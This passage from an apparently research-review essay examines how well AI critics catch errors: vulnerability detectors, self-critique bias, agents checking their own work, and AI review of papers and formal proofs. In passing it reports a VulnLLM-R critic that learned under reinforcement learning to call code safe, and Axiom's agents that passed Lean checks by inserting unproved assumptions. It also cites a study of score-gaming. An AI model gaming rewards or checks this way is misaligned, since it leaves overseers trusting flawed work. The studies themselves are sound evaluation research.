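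Zhu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that knowledge transfers to rare types. Their system had the highest score on the rare classes, but its lead over GPTLens was only 3.9 percentage points there, compared with 12.6 on the common ones, so past cases seem to help most with types that have many of them. The benchmark has 435 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. Only 8.3% of the vulnerable functions, about 36, are in the rare half, so a lead of 3.9 points amounts to one or two functions.

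A class with only one example in a test set can still have hundreds of examples in a model's pretraining text, and the collection of past vulnerabilities can include it too. The cases in this experiment that came closest to testing an absent class were the 0.7% in which the search found nothing relevant. The system caught no vulnerabilities among them, but there were only about six functions, and some of those presumably had no vulnerabilities to catch.

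The other similar-looking test changes the dataset. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Li, Bui and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on public collections of vulnerable code. They tested each detector on unused examples from its own collection, then on an independent benchmark, BenchVul. For each of the 25 weaknesses that MITRE ranks as most dangerous, BenchVul contains 50 vulnerable functions and their repaired versions. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

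A detector trained on the BigVul collection had an accuracy of 77.6% on BigVul and 51.9% on BenchVul. It caught 91.2% of the vulnerable functions in BenchVul, but its precision of 51.1% implies that it also flagged about 87% of the repaired ones. Its F1 was 0.651, but flagging every function would have scored 0.667, so the researchers relied on accuracy. The accuracy of a detector trained on another collection, CVEfixes, fell from 71.3% on CVEfixes to 60.7% on BenchVul.

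These failures mostly involved kinds of error already in the training data. BigVul contains many memory errors, and BenchVul tests for memory errors too. When the researchers restricted BenchVul to C and C++, BigVul's main languages, the detector's accuracy was still only 55.2%. Part of the problem was BigVul's quality. After the researchers removed repeated pairs, the "vulnerable" and "repaired" functions were identical apart from spacing in 94% of the remaining pairs. A detector trained on such data may learn the data's peculiarities instead of what makes code unsafe.

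Peculiarities of a dataset could also make a held-out test too easy. VulnLLM-R's held-out functions came from the same collections as its training functions. One of these, Juliet, has programs that follow common patterns whatever weakness they contain, so a model could learn how vulnerable and sound versions differ there and apply this to a class it had never trained on. The researchers removed obvious clues, such as functions named "good" and "bad", but subtler ones may remain. A test that holds out the kind of error but keeps the same source may therefore overstate transfer, while one that changes both may understate it, because the new source could also lower the score.

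By contrast, the detector trained on TitanVul, a collection that language models had checked for mislabelled and incomplete examples, was more accurate on BenchVul (76.7%) than on TitanVul itself (58.4%). A low score on a detector's own dataset therefore doesn't always mean that the detector has learned little. Adding artificial examples to TitanVul raised the BenchVul score to 87.4%, but the system that generated them had also produced some of BenchVul, so part of that gain may come from familiarity with that system's output.

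### When the prompt names the fault

A critic can recognise a kind of error when given a description of it but miss it without one. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured this difference in *Critical or Compliant?*. They took sound explanations of moral judgements about a picture and a short text, and planted one of three kinds of error in each: an omission, which removed a step that the conclusion depended on; a contradiction, which reversed an earlier claim; or a hallucination, which added a detail found in neither the picture nor the text.

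They then gave a model three different prompts for finding the errors. In the first, they asked only whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. In the second, they defined the three types and asked which, if any, was present. In the third, they also told the model to check whether a necessary premise was missing.

| Prompt | Omissions found | Contradictions found | Hallucinations found | False alarm rate |
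|---|---|---|---|---|
| General question | 31% | 75% | 82% | 20% |
| List of error types | 79% | 98% | 99% | 20% |
| Aimed at omissions | 90% | 82% | 80% | 50% |

Listing the error types raised detection of omissions by 48 percentage points without increasing false alarms. The model could evidently recognise most of the omissions but usually didn't report them when asked a general question. The prompt aimed at omissions found a few more but raised many more false alarms. If half the explanations were sound and half contained an omission, about 80% of the flags would be correct with the list of types, but only 64% with the prompt aimed at omissions. That prompt also made the model worse at finding the other two kinds of error.

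Omissions are hard to notice because nothing on the page is wrong. When the researchers asked 800 people the general question, those who read explanations with omissions noticed an error 39% of the time, compared with 69% for contradictions. The wording of the question may also matter, because a missing step isn't obviously a "factual or logical error". A model could notice the gap and still answer that there was no error. With the list of types, it knows what counts as a fault as well as where to look.

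The 48-point difference may be exaggerated. While preparing the explanations, the researchers had a model check each altered one against the same three types, and they redid any in which it couldn't confirm the intended error. This would tend to remove omissions that a model can't find even with the list. The test also covers only planted errors in one unusual subject. Still, the difference is large enough to matter for any held-out test. If the prompt describes the held-out kind of error, the test measures whether the critic can apply a description, which a programmer facing an unknown kind of error couldn't provide. Park and colleagues similarly note that how much a model catches in automatic checking depends partly on whether its user already suspects that type of error.

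Kezendirane (2026) found in *Hacking or Just Failing?* that a capable model often described an unfamiliar form of score-gaming correctly but did not reliably judge it to be a fault.

Training can widen this gap by rewarding a critic for naming errors correctly. After their main training, the VulnLLM-R researchers tried reinforcement learning on difficult examples that the teachers had failed on. A correct verdict received the highest reward only if the CWE class was also correct, and a smaller reward otherwise. The model began to miss far more vulnerabilities. The researchers suspect that it had learned to call code safe because finding a weakness and naming its class was so much harder. They abandoned the method, but a critic trained this way would have a particular incentive not to report an error that fits no class it knows.

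### A stronger test

A better test would define the kinds of error by their causes before training begins and hold out closely related kinds together, such as out-of-bounds reads and writes. Researchers would also need to remove any discussion of the held-out kinds from the training critiques.

Researchers would then fine-tune three critics from the same base model. One would train on every kind of error, one on every kind except those held out, and one on every kind but with the same number of examples removed at random. Comparing the last two would show whether a drop comes from the missing kinds or from having less data. All three critics and the base model would review the same test items, and the researchers would score planted and natural errors separately. Some test items should come from sources that supplied no training data.

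The test set should pair each faulty item with a sound counterpart and include some sound work that looks unusual. The main prompt should be a general request to find faults, with no list of kinds. A second run, with the held-out kind described in the prompt, would show how much the description helps. A critique should count as successful only if it gives the right location and cause. It shouldn't have to give the error's catalogue number, because that would test memory of the catalogue.

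The number of examples depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. In the imaginary test of integer overflow, the base model caught 30% and the critic fine-tuned without that kind caught 45%. If two separate groups of examples were used, the usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the size of each group as

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

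where p₁ and p₂ are the two recalls. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With recalls of 0.30 and 0.45, n is 7.84 × 0.4575 / 0.0225, or about 160 faulty items.

Giving both critics the same items reduces the number, because items that both catch or both miss don't affect the comparison. Suppose the fine-tuned critic catches 20% of the items that only it can find, and the base model catches 5% that the fine-tuned critic misses. The difference δ is 0.15, and the two disagree on a share d of 0.25. The formula becomes

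n = [1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²)]² / δ²,

which gives about 85.

These 85 items would be enough for a conclusion about integer overflow, but not about new kinds of error in general. If a critic catches one overflow, it will probably catch other overflows, so 85 examples of a single kind are a bit like asking one person the same question 85 times. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the total number of items by

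1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of items per kind and ρ measures how similar the results within a kind are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Nobody has measured ρ for critics, but 0.2 is a reasonable guess. With that value, 20 examples of one kind are worth about four independent ones, and no number of examples can make a single kind worth more than five. To reach the equivalent of 85 independent items, researchers would need about 21 held-out kinds with 20 examples each, or 420 faulty items.

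By the same calculation, VulnLLM-R's 14 held-out C classes count as about 52 independent examples and its six Python classes as about 13, if they are of typical size. BenchVul's 1,250 vulnerable functions in 25 classes would count as about 116, or fewer after merging closely related classes. That would be enough if every class were held out once, which researchers could do in five rounds of fine-tuning, leaving out five different classes each time. The repaired functions would serve as the sound examples, and about 200 of them would be enough to distinguish a false alarm rate of 10% from one of 20%, before the same correction for similarity.

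## Models judging their own work

In Python, `round(2.5)` gives 2, because the language rounds halves to the nearest even number. A model that assumes it gives 3 might use `round` in a billing program that should round halves up. If the same model then reviews the program by reading it, it will apply the same assumption and find nothing wrong. Self-critique, a model's critique of its own work, is a special case because the assumption that produced a mistake may also be the standard the model uses to check for it.

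A false belief is a different problem from an error the model was never shown. A model that had seen no rounding bugs in training but had learned the correct rule could work out that 2.5 becomes 2 and flag the error. The model with the wrong rule may have trained on plenty of rounding code. If enough of its tutorials gave the wrong rule, it learned that the faulty program is correct, much as a model trained on code from the early 1990s would learn that `printf(name)` is normal. More examples of other errors wouldn't change that belief, but running the program on 2.5 would expose the mistake.

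Many mistakes are random slips rather than the result of false beliefs. Models usually choose tokens partly at random, so a model that nearly always adds correctly will sometimes get a sum wrong, and a second look should catch most of these slips. Having the model solve the problem several times from scratch helps to tell slips from false beliefs. A mistake that appears in one attempt out of ten is a slip, but if the model makes the same mistake in nine out of ten, asking it to check its work will probably not help.

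### Wrong answers with the author hidden

If shared beliefs matter, a model should accept its own wrong answers more readily than other models', even when it doesn't know who wrote them. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verification Mirage* with questions about medical images, such as where in the body a finding is. Six small open models produced 20,394 wrong answers. Each model then judged all of them in a fresh session, without being told who wrote them.

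A model might accept many of its own wrong answers because it accepts nearly everything, or because its wrong answers are unusually convincing to every judge. After the statistical analysis controlled for both effects, the odds of a judge accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the judge had written it as when another model had. For example, if a model accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. An odds ratio of 2.3 would mean that it accepts 78% of its own wrong answers, and a ratio of 8.5 would mean 93%.

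| Model | Odds ratio for its own wrong answers | Extra acceptance of its own wrong answers | Extra acceptance of its own right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 8.5 | 13 points | 14 points |
| Gemma-4 | 5.4 | 36 points | 10 points |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision | 4.4 | 18 points | 8 points |
| Qwen3-VL | 3.2 | 14 points | 13 points |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.4 | 6 points | 13 points |
| Lingshu | 2.3 | 19 points | 5 points |

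The last two columns, from a smaller test with 600 right and 600 wrong answers, show how much more often each model accepted its own answers than other models' answers. On average, this preference was 7 percentage points stronger for wrong answers, so Jin and colleagues concluded that a general preference for one's own work can't fully explain the effect. But that average depends heavily on Gemma-4. For MedGemma, which had the highest odds ratio, the preference was about equally strong for right and wrong answers, and for Phi-4 it was stronger for right answers.

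However, shared belief would also produce a general preference. A critic that solves the problem again and compares the results will approve its own answer whether it is right or wrong. A more awkward possibility is that a model simply rates its own phrasing as more convincing. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't identified the mechanism. Having another model reword each wrong answer would help, since this should shrink the preference only if it is based on phrasing.

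Another experiment in the study supports the shared-belief explanation. The models answered questions again without seeing their first answers. After 1,503 wrong first answers, the second attempt repeated the same error or a compatible one in 76% of cases, made a different or unclear error in 16%, and was right in 8%. Some of this repetition could be mechanical, because the study ran some of its steps without randomness, and a model run that way tends to give the same answer to the same question. Either way, a second attempt was of little use as a check.

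As a result, self-correction lowered the models' average accuracy from 41.2% to 38.6% over five rounds of answering, judging and revising. Depending on the dataset, the models ended up accepting a wrong answer in 67% to 96% of the cases where their first answer was wrong. Huang and colleagues had already argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that self-correction can fail without informative outside feedback.

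Jin and colleagues cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 73% to 40% by having the model check a narrower question. The model first answers the original question again from scratch, then turns the difference between its two answers into a neutral question about the image, such as whether a spot lies left or right of the midline. A new session answers that question without seeing either answer, and another matches the observation to the answers without knowing which came first. But the published averages imply that the share of right answers rejected rose from about 16% to 38%, so much of the change came from stricter judging.

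### Critics from other model families

If a model's own beliefs interfere with its critique of its own work, a different model should be a better critic. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared self-critique with judgements by models of the same family, such as two sizes of Llama 3, and by models of other families. The problems ranged from sudoku and competition mathematics to factual questions.

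One measure of a critic's usefulness is the share of the answers it accepts that are right, minus the share of all answers that are right. If a model gets 60% of its answers right, and a critic accepts 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, then 77% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 17 percentage points. If the critic accepts 70% of the wrong answers instead, the gain is only 6 points.

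Gains were largest when the critic came from a different model family, smaller when it came from the same family, and smallest when the model critiqued itself. Models that solved problems better gained no more from self-critique than weaker models, but they were more useful critics of other families' work.

Lu and colleagues then converted each model's solutions into numbers representing their meaning and measured how similar different models' solutions were. Critics accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. This is suggestive, but similarity is an imperfect measure of shared belief. Two strong models will write similar solutions because both are often right, and strong models' mistakes may be harder for any critic to catch.

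Self-critique may also add little because the strongest models already check their work while solving. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models wrote phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" in 96% and 73% of their solutions, respectively, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. An error in a finished Qwen3 answer has therefore usually passed one self-check, and a second is unlikely to catch it, though a model with different weaknesses might.

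Gains were also larger in logic and mathematics, where a critic can often check answers against rules, than in factual recall, where checking an answer relies on the same memory that produced it.

### Subtler mistakes from stronger models

Strong models' mistakes are harder to catch. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's solutions, and compared how well they caught mistakes by weaker and stronger writers on problems that every writer had got wrong at least once. Nearly every judge rejected fewer wrong solutions as the writers got stronger. Weak models often contradicted themselves, which revealed the mistake. A strong model might miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so the solution looked sound.

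In one comparison, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. The gap could reflect Qwen3-32B's greater strength, its similarity to the critic, or both, since the two are Qwen models. But Zhou and colleagues found a similar decline when the critic was GPT-4o, which comes from a different developer than the other 14 models, so similarity can't be the whole explanation.

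Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju found the same pattern on school-level word problems in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026). OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, and 55% of those from one with 14 billion. The larger model solves most of the easy problems, so its mistakes also tend to come from harder ones.

A model can seem biased towards its own work when its mistakes are hard to spot. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematical experts graded 1,860 steps in solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent olympiad-level problems. The three models then judged the same steps. Gemini was worse at catching its own mistakes than the other models' mistakes. This is more likely because its mistakes were hard to spot than because it judged them using the same mistaken beliefs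 that had produced them, since GPT-5 was also worst at catching Gemini's mistakes and caught its own more often.

Self-critique worked to some extent here. On most problems, each model's judgments of its own steps were correct more often than the steps themselves. If a model had approved every step, the two rates would have been equal, so the models must have rejected more wrong steps than right ones. The grading made this easier because it counted every step that relied on an earlier mistake as wrong.

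The same objection does not apply to the results on medical images, because the analysis accounted for how convincing each model's errors were to all six judges. These results are the best evidence here that models favour their own mistakes, although all six models were small.

### Agents that test their own work

Besides rereading its work, an agent can test it, for example by running the billing program and seeing a 2 where it expected a 3. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured how well such checks work in ten agents that complete tasks by typing commands on a computer. Language models read the record of each task to find when the agent first had a complete solution and what its later checks concluded. The researchers then rebuilt the computer's state at that point and ran the task's official tests.

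The agents checked their first complete solution 99.5% of the time. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong in 93% of cases. But the checks missed 39% of the wrong solutions, and only 52% of the solutions that passed were right, so passing a check was poor evidence that a solution was right. These averages are consistent with roughly 31 of every 100 solutions being right. About 28 of those would pass, along with about 27 of the 69 wrong ones.

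These figures describe first complete solutions, so an agent may have fixed some of the undetected errors later. Luo and colleagues found that the agents repaired 49% of the errors they detected, or about 30% of all wrong first solutions. Accuracy rose by an average of 25 percentage points from the first solution to the final one, much better than the result of the five rounds of self-correction on medical images. The agents could get new evidence from the computer, while the models in the medical study could only re-examine the same image.

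But the agent still decides what to test. In one of the paper's examples, an agent wrote a script that waits for a database to start. It found its mistake by trying an address with a port number, which the script misread as the database's name. With a simpler address, the script might have seemed to work. Similarly, an agent that writes a billing program as though Python always rounded halves up might test it on 2.4 and 2.6 and find no error.

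Luo and colleagues also found a way to train models to check their work better. They had a model write a complete solution and a stronger model check and repair it. They then trained the first model to imitate only the stronger model's part. On the same set of tasks, its success rate rose by 10 to 17 percentage points, compared with 1 to 9 points when it imitated the stronger model's work from start to finish. Like the critic that Xie and colleagues trained on its parent model's programs, these models learned from on-policy errors rather than planted ones. Part of the gain came from the first solutions, which improved by 5.5 points on average.

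### Errors that a correction loop can't reach

Developers can also use a critic to decide what a model should learn from. The critic rejects some of the model's answers, a stronger model supplies corrections, and the original model trains on them. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 20% of them wrong, and the critic accepts 40% of the wrong ones:

0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08.

So 80 answers, or 8% of the total, are undetected errors. The critic rejects the other 120 wrong answers, and the model trains on their corrections. The model gets no direct signal that the 80 are wrong, because the loop treats them like right answers.

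If this training removed every detected error and changed nothing else, the model's error rate would fall from 20% to 8%, and the critic would then find no errors. Users would see no improvement in accuracy. Assuming the earlier corrections were right, they would receive 80 wrong answers in every 1,000 both before and after the training.

Rajput and colleagues present this as a conjecture with exceptions. Training on the detected errors may improve the model generally, and so remove some undetected ones too. In their simulation, undetected errors fell from 33% of answers to 25%, but never approached zero. When the simulated model also trained on answers the critic had accepted, it learned from some mistakes as if they were correct, and undetected errors fell only to 30%. The conjecture also assumes that neither the questions nor the critic's weaknesses change.

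The researchers couldn't confirm the conjecture on real language models, because the training made those models worse. In one run, the true error rate of the answers that reached users ranged from 14% to 32%, while an estimate based on the critic's verdicts stayed near 3%. Even for a single run, that gap is too large to dismiss, and it shows why we can't use a critic's own verdicts to measure the errors it misses.

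A stronger critic accepts fewer wrong answers but can also flag correct ones. On harder mathematics problems, replacing gpt-4o-mini with either of two stronger critics cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 42% to between 5% and 9%. But one of them, gpt-4.1, flagged 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, so at least 7 of every 46 flags were false alarms.

Undetected errors are also unlikely to be a random sample of all errors. If the critic misses an entire kind of error, the loop never produces a corrected example of it. The model can then stop making such errors only through general improvement.

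### When two critics miss the same errors

Adding a second critic is the obvious remedy, but it only helps with errors that the first one misses. If each critic misses a share m of the errors, the share that both miss is

m² + r × m(1 − m),

where r is the correlation between their misses, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. With m = 0.4, two independent critics jointly miss 16% of errors. If r is 0.5, they miss 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24, or 28%. Of the 200 wrong answers in the earlier example, one critic misses 80, two independent critics miss 32, and two correlated ones miss 56.

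Asking the same model twice is the worst case, because r may be close to 1 for errors that come from its beliefs. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that taking a majority vote among one model's repeated judgements improved accuracy over the first three to five votes but barely after that. Voting can correct occasional errors, but not a mistake that the model makes every time. On the olympiad solutions, Pandit and colleagues found that voting made almost no difference for gpt-oss-20B. Letting it reason for longer raised its F1, which in that study combines accuracy on right and wrong steps, from 60% to 71%.

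The evidence on combining different models is more encouraging, because models that make different mistakes can compensate for each other's errors. Peng and colleagues had models decide whether research reports and records of coding agents' work met particular requirements, then compared the verdicts with those of human annotators. The mistakes of three leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, overlapped by an average of only 16% on the reports and 21% on the coding. On coding, GPT-5.4 was often too strict, treating optional conditions as requirements, while the other two sometimes failed to notice missing steps.

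A low overlap doesn't mean the models' mistakes are independent. The three models were wrong in roughly 5 to 15% of their judgements. If the overlap is the share of two models' combined mistakes that both made, independent models would overlap by only about 4% on the reports and 7% on the coding. The reported figures would then correspond to a correlation of a little over 0.2. At that level, two critics that each miss 40% of errors would jointly miss about 21%, compared with 16% if their misses were independent and 40% if they missed the same errors. But the overlap counts false alarms as well as missed faults, so the correlation between misses alone could be higher or lower.

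An average correlation can also hide a shared weakness. Models from different developers presumably learn from much of the same public text, so they may share some false beliefs. Suppose 80% of errors belong to familiar kinds, of which each critic independently misses a quarter, and the other 20% belong to an unfamiliar kind that no critic catches. Each critic misses 40% of errors overall, and two together miss 25%. A third critic would reduce this to about 21%, but no number of critics could reduce it below 20%.

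## Errors nobody had recorded, in papers and software

Critics have found mistakes in published papers, decades-old proofs and working software that people had missed for years. Nobody planted these errors, and often nobody had reported them. But an unrecorded error can still be of a familiar kind. If a model finds a wrong minus sign in a proof from 1986, it has found a common kind of error, even though the discovery may matter a great deal to mathematicians who rely on the proof. Someone has to sort the discoveries by kind before they can count as evidence that critics find new kinds of error.

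### Errors that authors admitted

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPOT, a test built from real mistakes in 83 scientific papers. The researchers started with authors' explanations for withdrawing papers from a public archive, and with comments on PubPeer, a website where readers report problems in published work. They kept an error only if it was visible in the paper itself and the paper's authors had acknowledged it. Of the 91 errors left, 59 led to corrections and 32 to retractions.

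A model gets the text and images of a whole paper and has to list every error and its location. The best of ten models, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors on average, and only 6.1% of its reports matched a known error. It made roughly 300 reports to find 19 errors.

Results differ widely between kinds of error, which the averages don't show. The table shows the share of each kind that three of the models found when they had four attempts at each paper.

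| Model | Equations and proofs (37 errors) | Duplicated or manipulated figures (27 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 62.6% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | under 5% | 44.4% |

Duplicated figures are one of the best-known problems in science. They were so common in the original collection that the researchers removed some to stop them from dominating the test. o3's pretraining text surely included many discussions of them, yet o3 caught none, probably because it compares images poorly. A recall of zero therefore doesn't show that a kind of error was new to the model.

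In one attempt, o3 found 18.4% of all the errors, and in four it found 37.8%, by a slightly different measure from the one that gave 21.1%. Four attempts would have found about 56% if every error had the same independent chance of being caught each time, so some errors were evidently much harder for o3 than others.

SPOT can't show whether critics find new kinds of error. The researchers created its six categories by grouping the errors they had collected, so every one of those errors fits a category. One category, incorrect mathematical derivations, would cover almost anything that can go wrong in a proof. Someone had also recognised and explained every error before it entered the test.

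The scoring even penalises new discoveries, because it counts a report of a real error as a false alarm if the authors hadn't acknowledged the error. Son and colleagues think such cases are very unlikely, based on expert reviews of some of the reports in mathematics and materials science. The experts found that models often misunderstood the work as a student might, or lacked specialist knowledge that is probably absent from the web.

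A similar study suggests that unacknowledged errors might be more common. Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, had models list up to five serious problems in each of 245 withdrawn papers. o3's list included the authors' stated reason for withdrawal in 118 papers (48.2%). Two models then judged whether each reported problem was real, and both accepted 350 of o3's. If they were right, o3 probably found more real problems that the authors hadn't mentioned than ones they had. But one of the judges was o3 itself, and no expert checked the 350, so we don't know how many are false alarms.

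### Google's Paper Assistant Tool

By 2026 the results on mathematical errors looked much better. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides a paper into parts and uses more computing power on the difficult ones. Separate agents check each part with the whole paper as context. A final agent combines their reports, removes duplicates and uses Google search to check for invented papers or theorems.

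The researchers tested the system on the 26 mathematics and computer science papers in SPOT that had errors in equations or proofs. These papers contained 29 such errors. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%), while the full system, using the same model, found 26 (89.7%). With so few errors, the system's true recall on papers like these could plausibly be from about 74% to 96%.

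Jayaram and colleagues list SPOT's 21.1% beside these numbers but warn that they are not directly comparable. SPOT's number covers all six kinds of error, including errors in figures, which o3 never caught. The newer numbers cover only equations and proofs, which were o3's best category. The grading also differed. Son and colleagues required a critic to give the right location and describe the same error, while the Google researchers accepted any logically equivalent description, and one of them checked every grade.

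The measured success rate can depend heavily on which model does the grading. Zhang and Abernethy had two models grade the same reports by o3. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged that o3 had found the authors' error in 80.4% of the papers, while o3 itself put the figure at 50.2%. Newer models are probably much better at finding mathematical errors, but comparing 21.1% with 55.2% doesn't show how much better.

One of the 29 errors shows how the full system could catch a mistake without having trained on similar ones. A paper about Banach spaces, a type of abstract space, claimed that certain functions never increase a particular measure of size. The single call accepted the claim, but the full system constructed a counterexample that invalidated the paper's main theorem. A counterexample disproves a claim whatever mistake led to it, so the system could check the claim without matching it to a known kind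 of error.

Google also offered the tool, running on an earlier Gemini model, to authors about to submit papers to two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML. It reviewed more than 4,700 submissions. In a survey, 11.6% of the 124 STOC authors who responded and 35.4% of the 733 ICML authors who responded said it had found a problem in their theory that took more than an hour to fix. One author said it had found "an embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months".

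These are better examples of discovery than the SPOT results because the authors hadn't known about the errors. The smaller errors the researchers list are all familiar, such as missing absolute value signs, inequalities pointing the wrong way and off-by-one counts. Authors who had a good experience may have been more likely to reply to the survey, and those whose papers had undetected errors couldn't report them. Only 55.8% of the STOC authors and 64.8% of the ICML authors said the feedback was mostly or entirely factual, and one of the most frequent complaints was that the tool wrongly declared a proof incorrect.

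### Whether models had already seen the retractions

If a model's training text included a retraction notice, the model might be recalling the error rather than finding it. Son and colleagues tried to prevent this by using only papers from 2024 onwards. But they chose that date to suit GPT-4o, which they had used to filter the papers, and some of the tested models were newer. Gemini 3.1 Pro is newer still, so its training text could include some of the notices or SPOT's descriptions of the errors, which have been public since 2025.

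Searching the web is a more direct way to find the answer. Zhang and Abernethy switched off web access because authors' withdrawal comments are online. The Google tool's final agent can search the web. It does this to catch invented references, but a search for the paper could easily turn up the withdrawal notice.

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) tested how much three models remembered about retractions. The models had no web access and were given the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles that had attracted a lot of public attention. All the retractions were old enough that the training text could have included them. The models identified only 12% to 18% of the articles as retracted, and their explanations were often wrong. For example, Gemma 3 gave data fabrication as one reason for the retraction of an article on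 superconductivity, but the official notice was about the origin of the materials, the measurements and the processing of the data.

So memories of retraction notices probably don't explain most of the successes on SPOT, whose papers are presumably less famous. But 12% to 18% is far above the roughly 0.1% rate at which the models wrongly called other articles retracted, so they do retain some information about retractions. A model might also remember what was wrong with an argument without connecting it to a retraction. Many replies noted only that the title and abstract didn't mention a retraction, which suggests that the model hadn't tried to remember one.

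Researchers could test for leakage by comparing a model's recall on errors made public before and after its training cutoff. The withdrawn papers that Zhang and Abernethy used would suit the older group, since about 60% date from 2018 or earlier. If recall were much lower on the newer errors, and the papers were otherwise similar, a likely reason would be that the model remembered older errors from its training data.

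### Finding errors in almost everything

Thelwall also gave the three models the full text of about 34,000 articles from eight journals and asked whether each contained "clear errors" in its research methods, telling them not to mention errors they were unsure about. When the published counts for the eight journals are combined, DeepSeek R1 reported errors in 80% of the articles for which it gave a clear yes or no, GPT OSS in 89% and Gemma 3 in 99%. The rates varied much more between models than between journals.

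In a check of 30 articles, some of the claims were false and others were correct but trivial, such as a missing decimal point. Only two were plausible and potentially serious, and they were too complex to settle. Nobody knows how many of the 34,000 articles have faulty methods, so the exact false alarm rate is unknown. But an editor learns almost nothing from the verdict of a critic that flags 99% of articles.

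The mathematician Castillo-Ramirez (2026) had a very different experience with newer models. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged a mistake in five of them, and all five mistakes were real. One was in a paper that Castillo-Ramirez had co-written in 2023 and had long been unsure about. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found that the proof of one theorem wrongly described the kernels of certain functions (which inputs give the same output).

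All five of the AI's flags were correct, which is encouraging, but a critic that was right only half the time would have a 1 in 32 chance of the same result. It is also unclear how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers.

### What formal proofs exposed

Translating a proof into the language of a proof checker can also reveal errors, because the translator has to state every assumption and justify every step. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a project in which dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's mathematicians and engineers, did this for the classification of finite simple groups. The classification lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Its original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

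Most of the errors the project exposed were minor, such as typos, mistakes in tables and missing conditions, but the team also had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published work. 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news outlet, explains two of the mathematical errors.

One error was in a lemma in which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith claimed that two quantities were always equal. The agents found a group for which one quantity was 1 when the equation required 2. Replacing the equation with an inequality fixed the lemma, but a later argument relied on the equality, so the team had to extend an earlier part of the proof.

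The more serious error was in John Walter's 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important part of the classification. Walter assumed that a certain operation on groups in one family always led to other groups in that family. This is like assuming that subtracting one positive number from another always gives a positive number. The agents found a case in which the operation led to a group outside the family.

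Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true even though the proof was flawed. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues therefore used a different argument in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Axiom consulted two experts in group theory to find that argument, and the agents proved a new result in the process.

Both the agents and the proof checker deserve credit for finding the errors. A rejection by Lean's kernel doesn't show whether the original author or the translator made a mistake, and a failed attempt to prove a step may mean only that the step is difficult. The agents resolved these uncertainties by finding counterexamples, but they might never have looked for them if they could have skipped the step in Lean.

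The agents made mistakes of their own that Lean did not catch. Early in the project, they sometimes completed a task by adding an unproved assumption. Lean accepted these proofs because the conclusion followed from the assumption. According to 机器之心, Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines of code that depended on such assumptions.

Formal proofs can also expose errors in much smaller works. Zeilberger (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind project translated one of his papers into Lean and found a faulty step in a lemma's proof and an easy way to fix it. The lemma was true, and Zeilberger suspects that the referees read its proof too quickly because they already believed the conclusion. A critic that checks only whether a claim is true would also miss this kind of error.

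Bastounis and colleagues warn, however, that a system that only has to pass Lean's checks can change the argument as it translates, which may hide an error in the original. It can also prove only the special case it needs. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, found that some intermediate results in that proof covered only particular curves, so a mistake in the general version could have gone unnoticed. None of the differences Asher investigated was an error in the published work, so Axiom's 34 departures may not all have been errors.

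### A familiar mistake that got through

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an AI model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two had borrowed from that manuscript. About 45% of the 722 came with Lean code, but Xena notes that the three withdrawn papers did not.

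A wrong sign is one of the most familiar mathematical mistakes, and the model's training text must have included many corrected examples. Familiarity with this kind of error didn't prevent the model from making it or ensure that anyone caught it before publication. Any missed errors in Castillo-Ramirez's papers may be just as ordinary.

The table sorts the mathematical errors described above by the most specific familiar kind that seems to fit.

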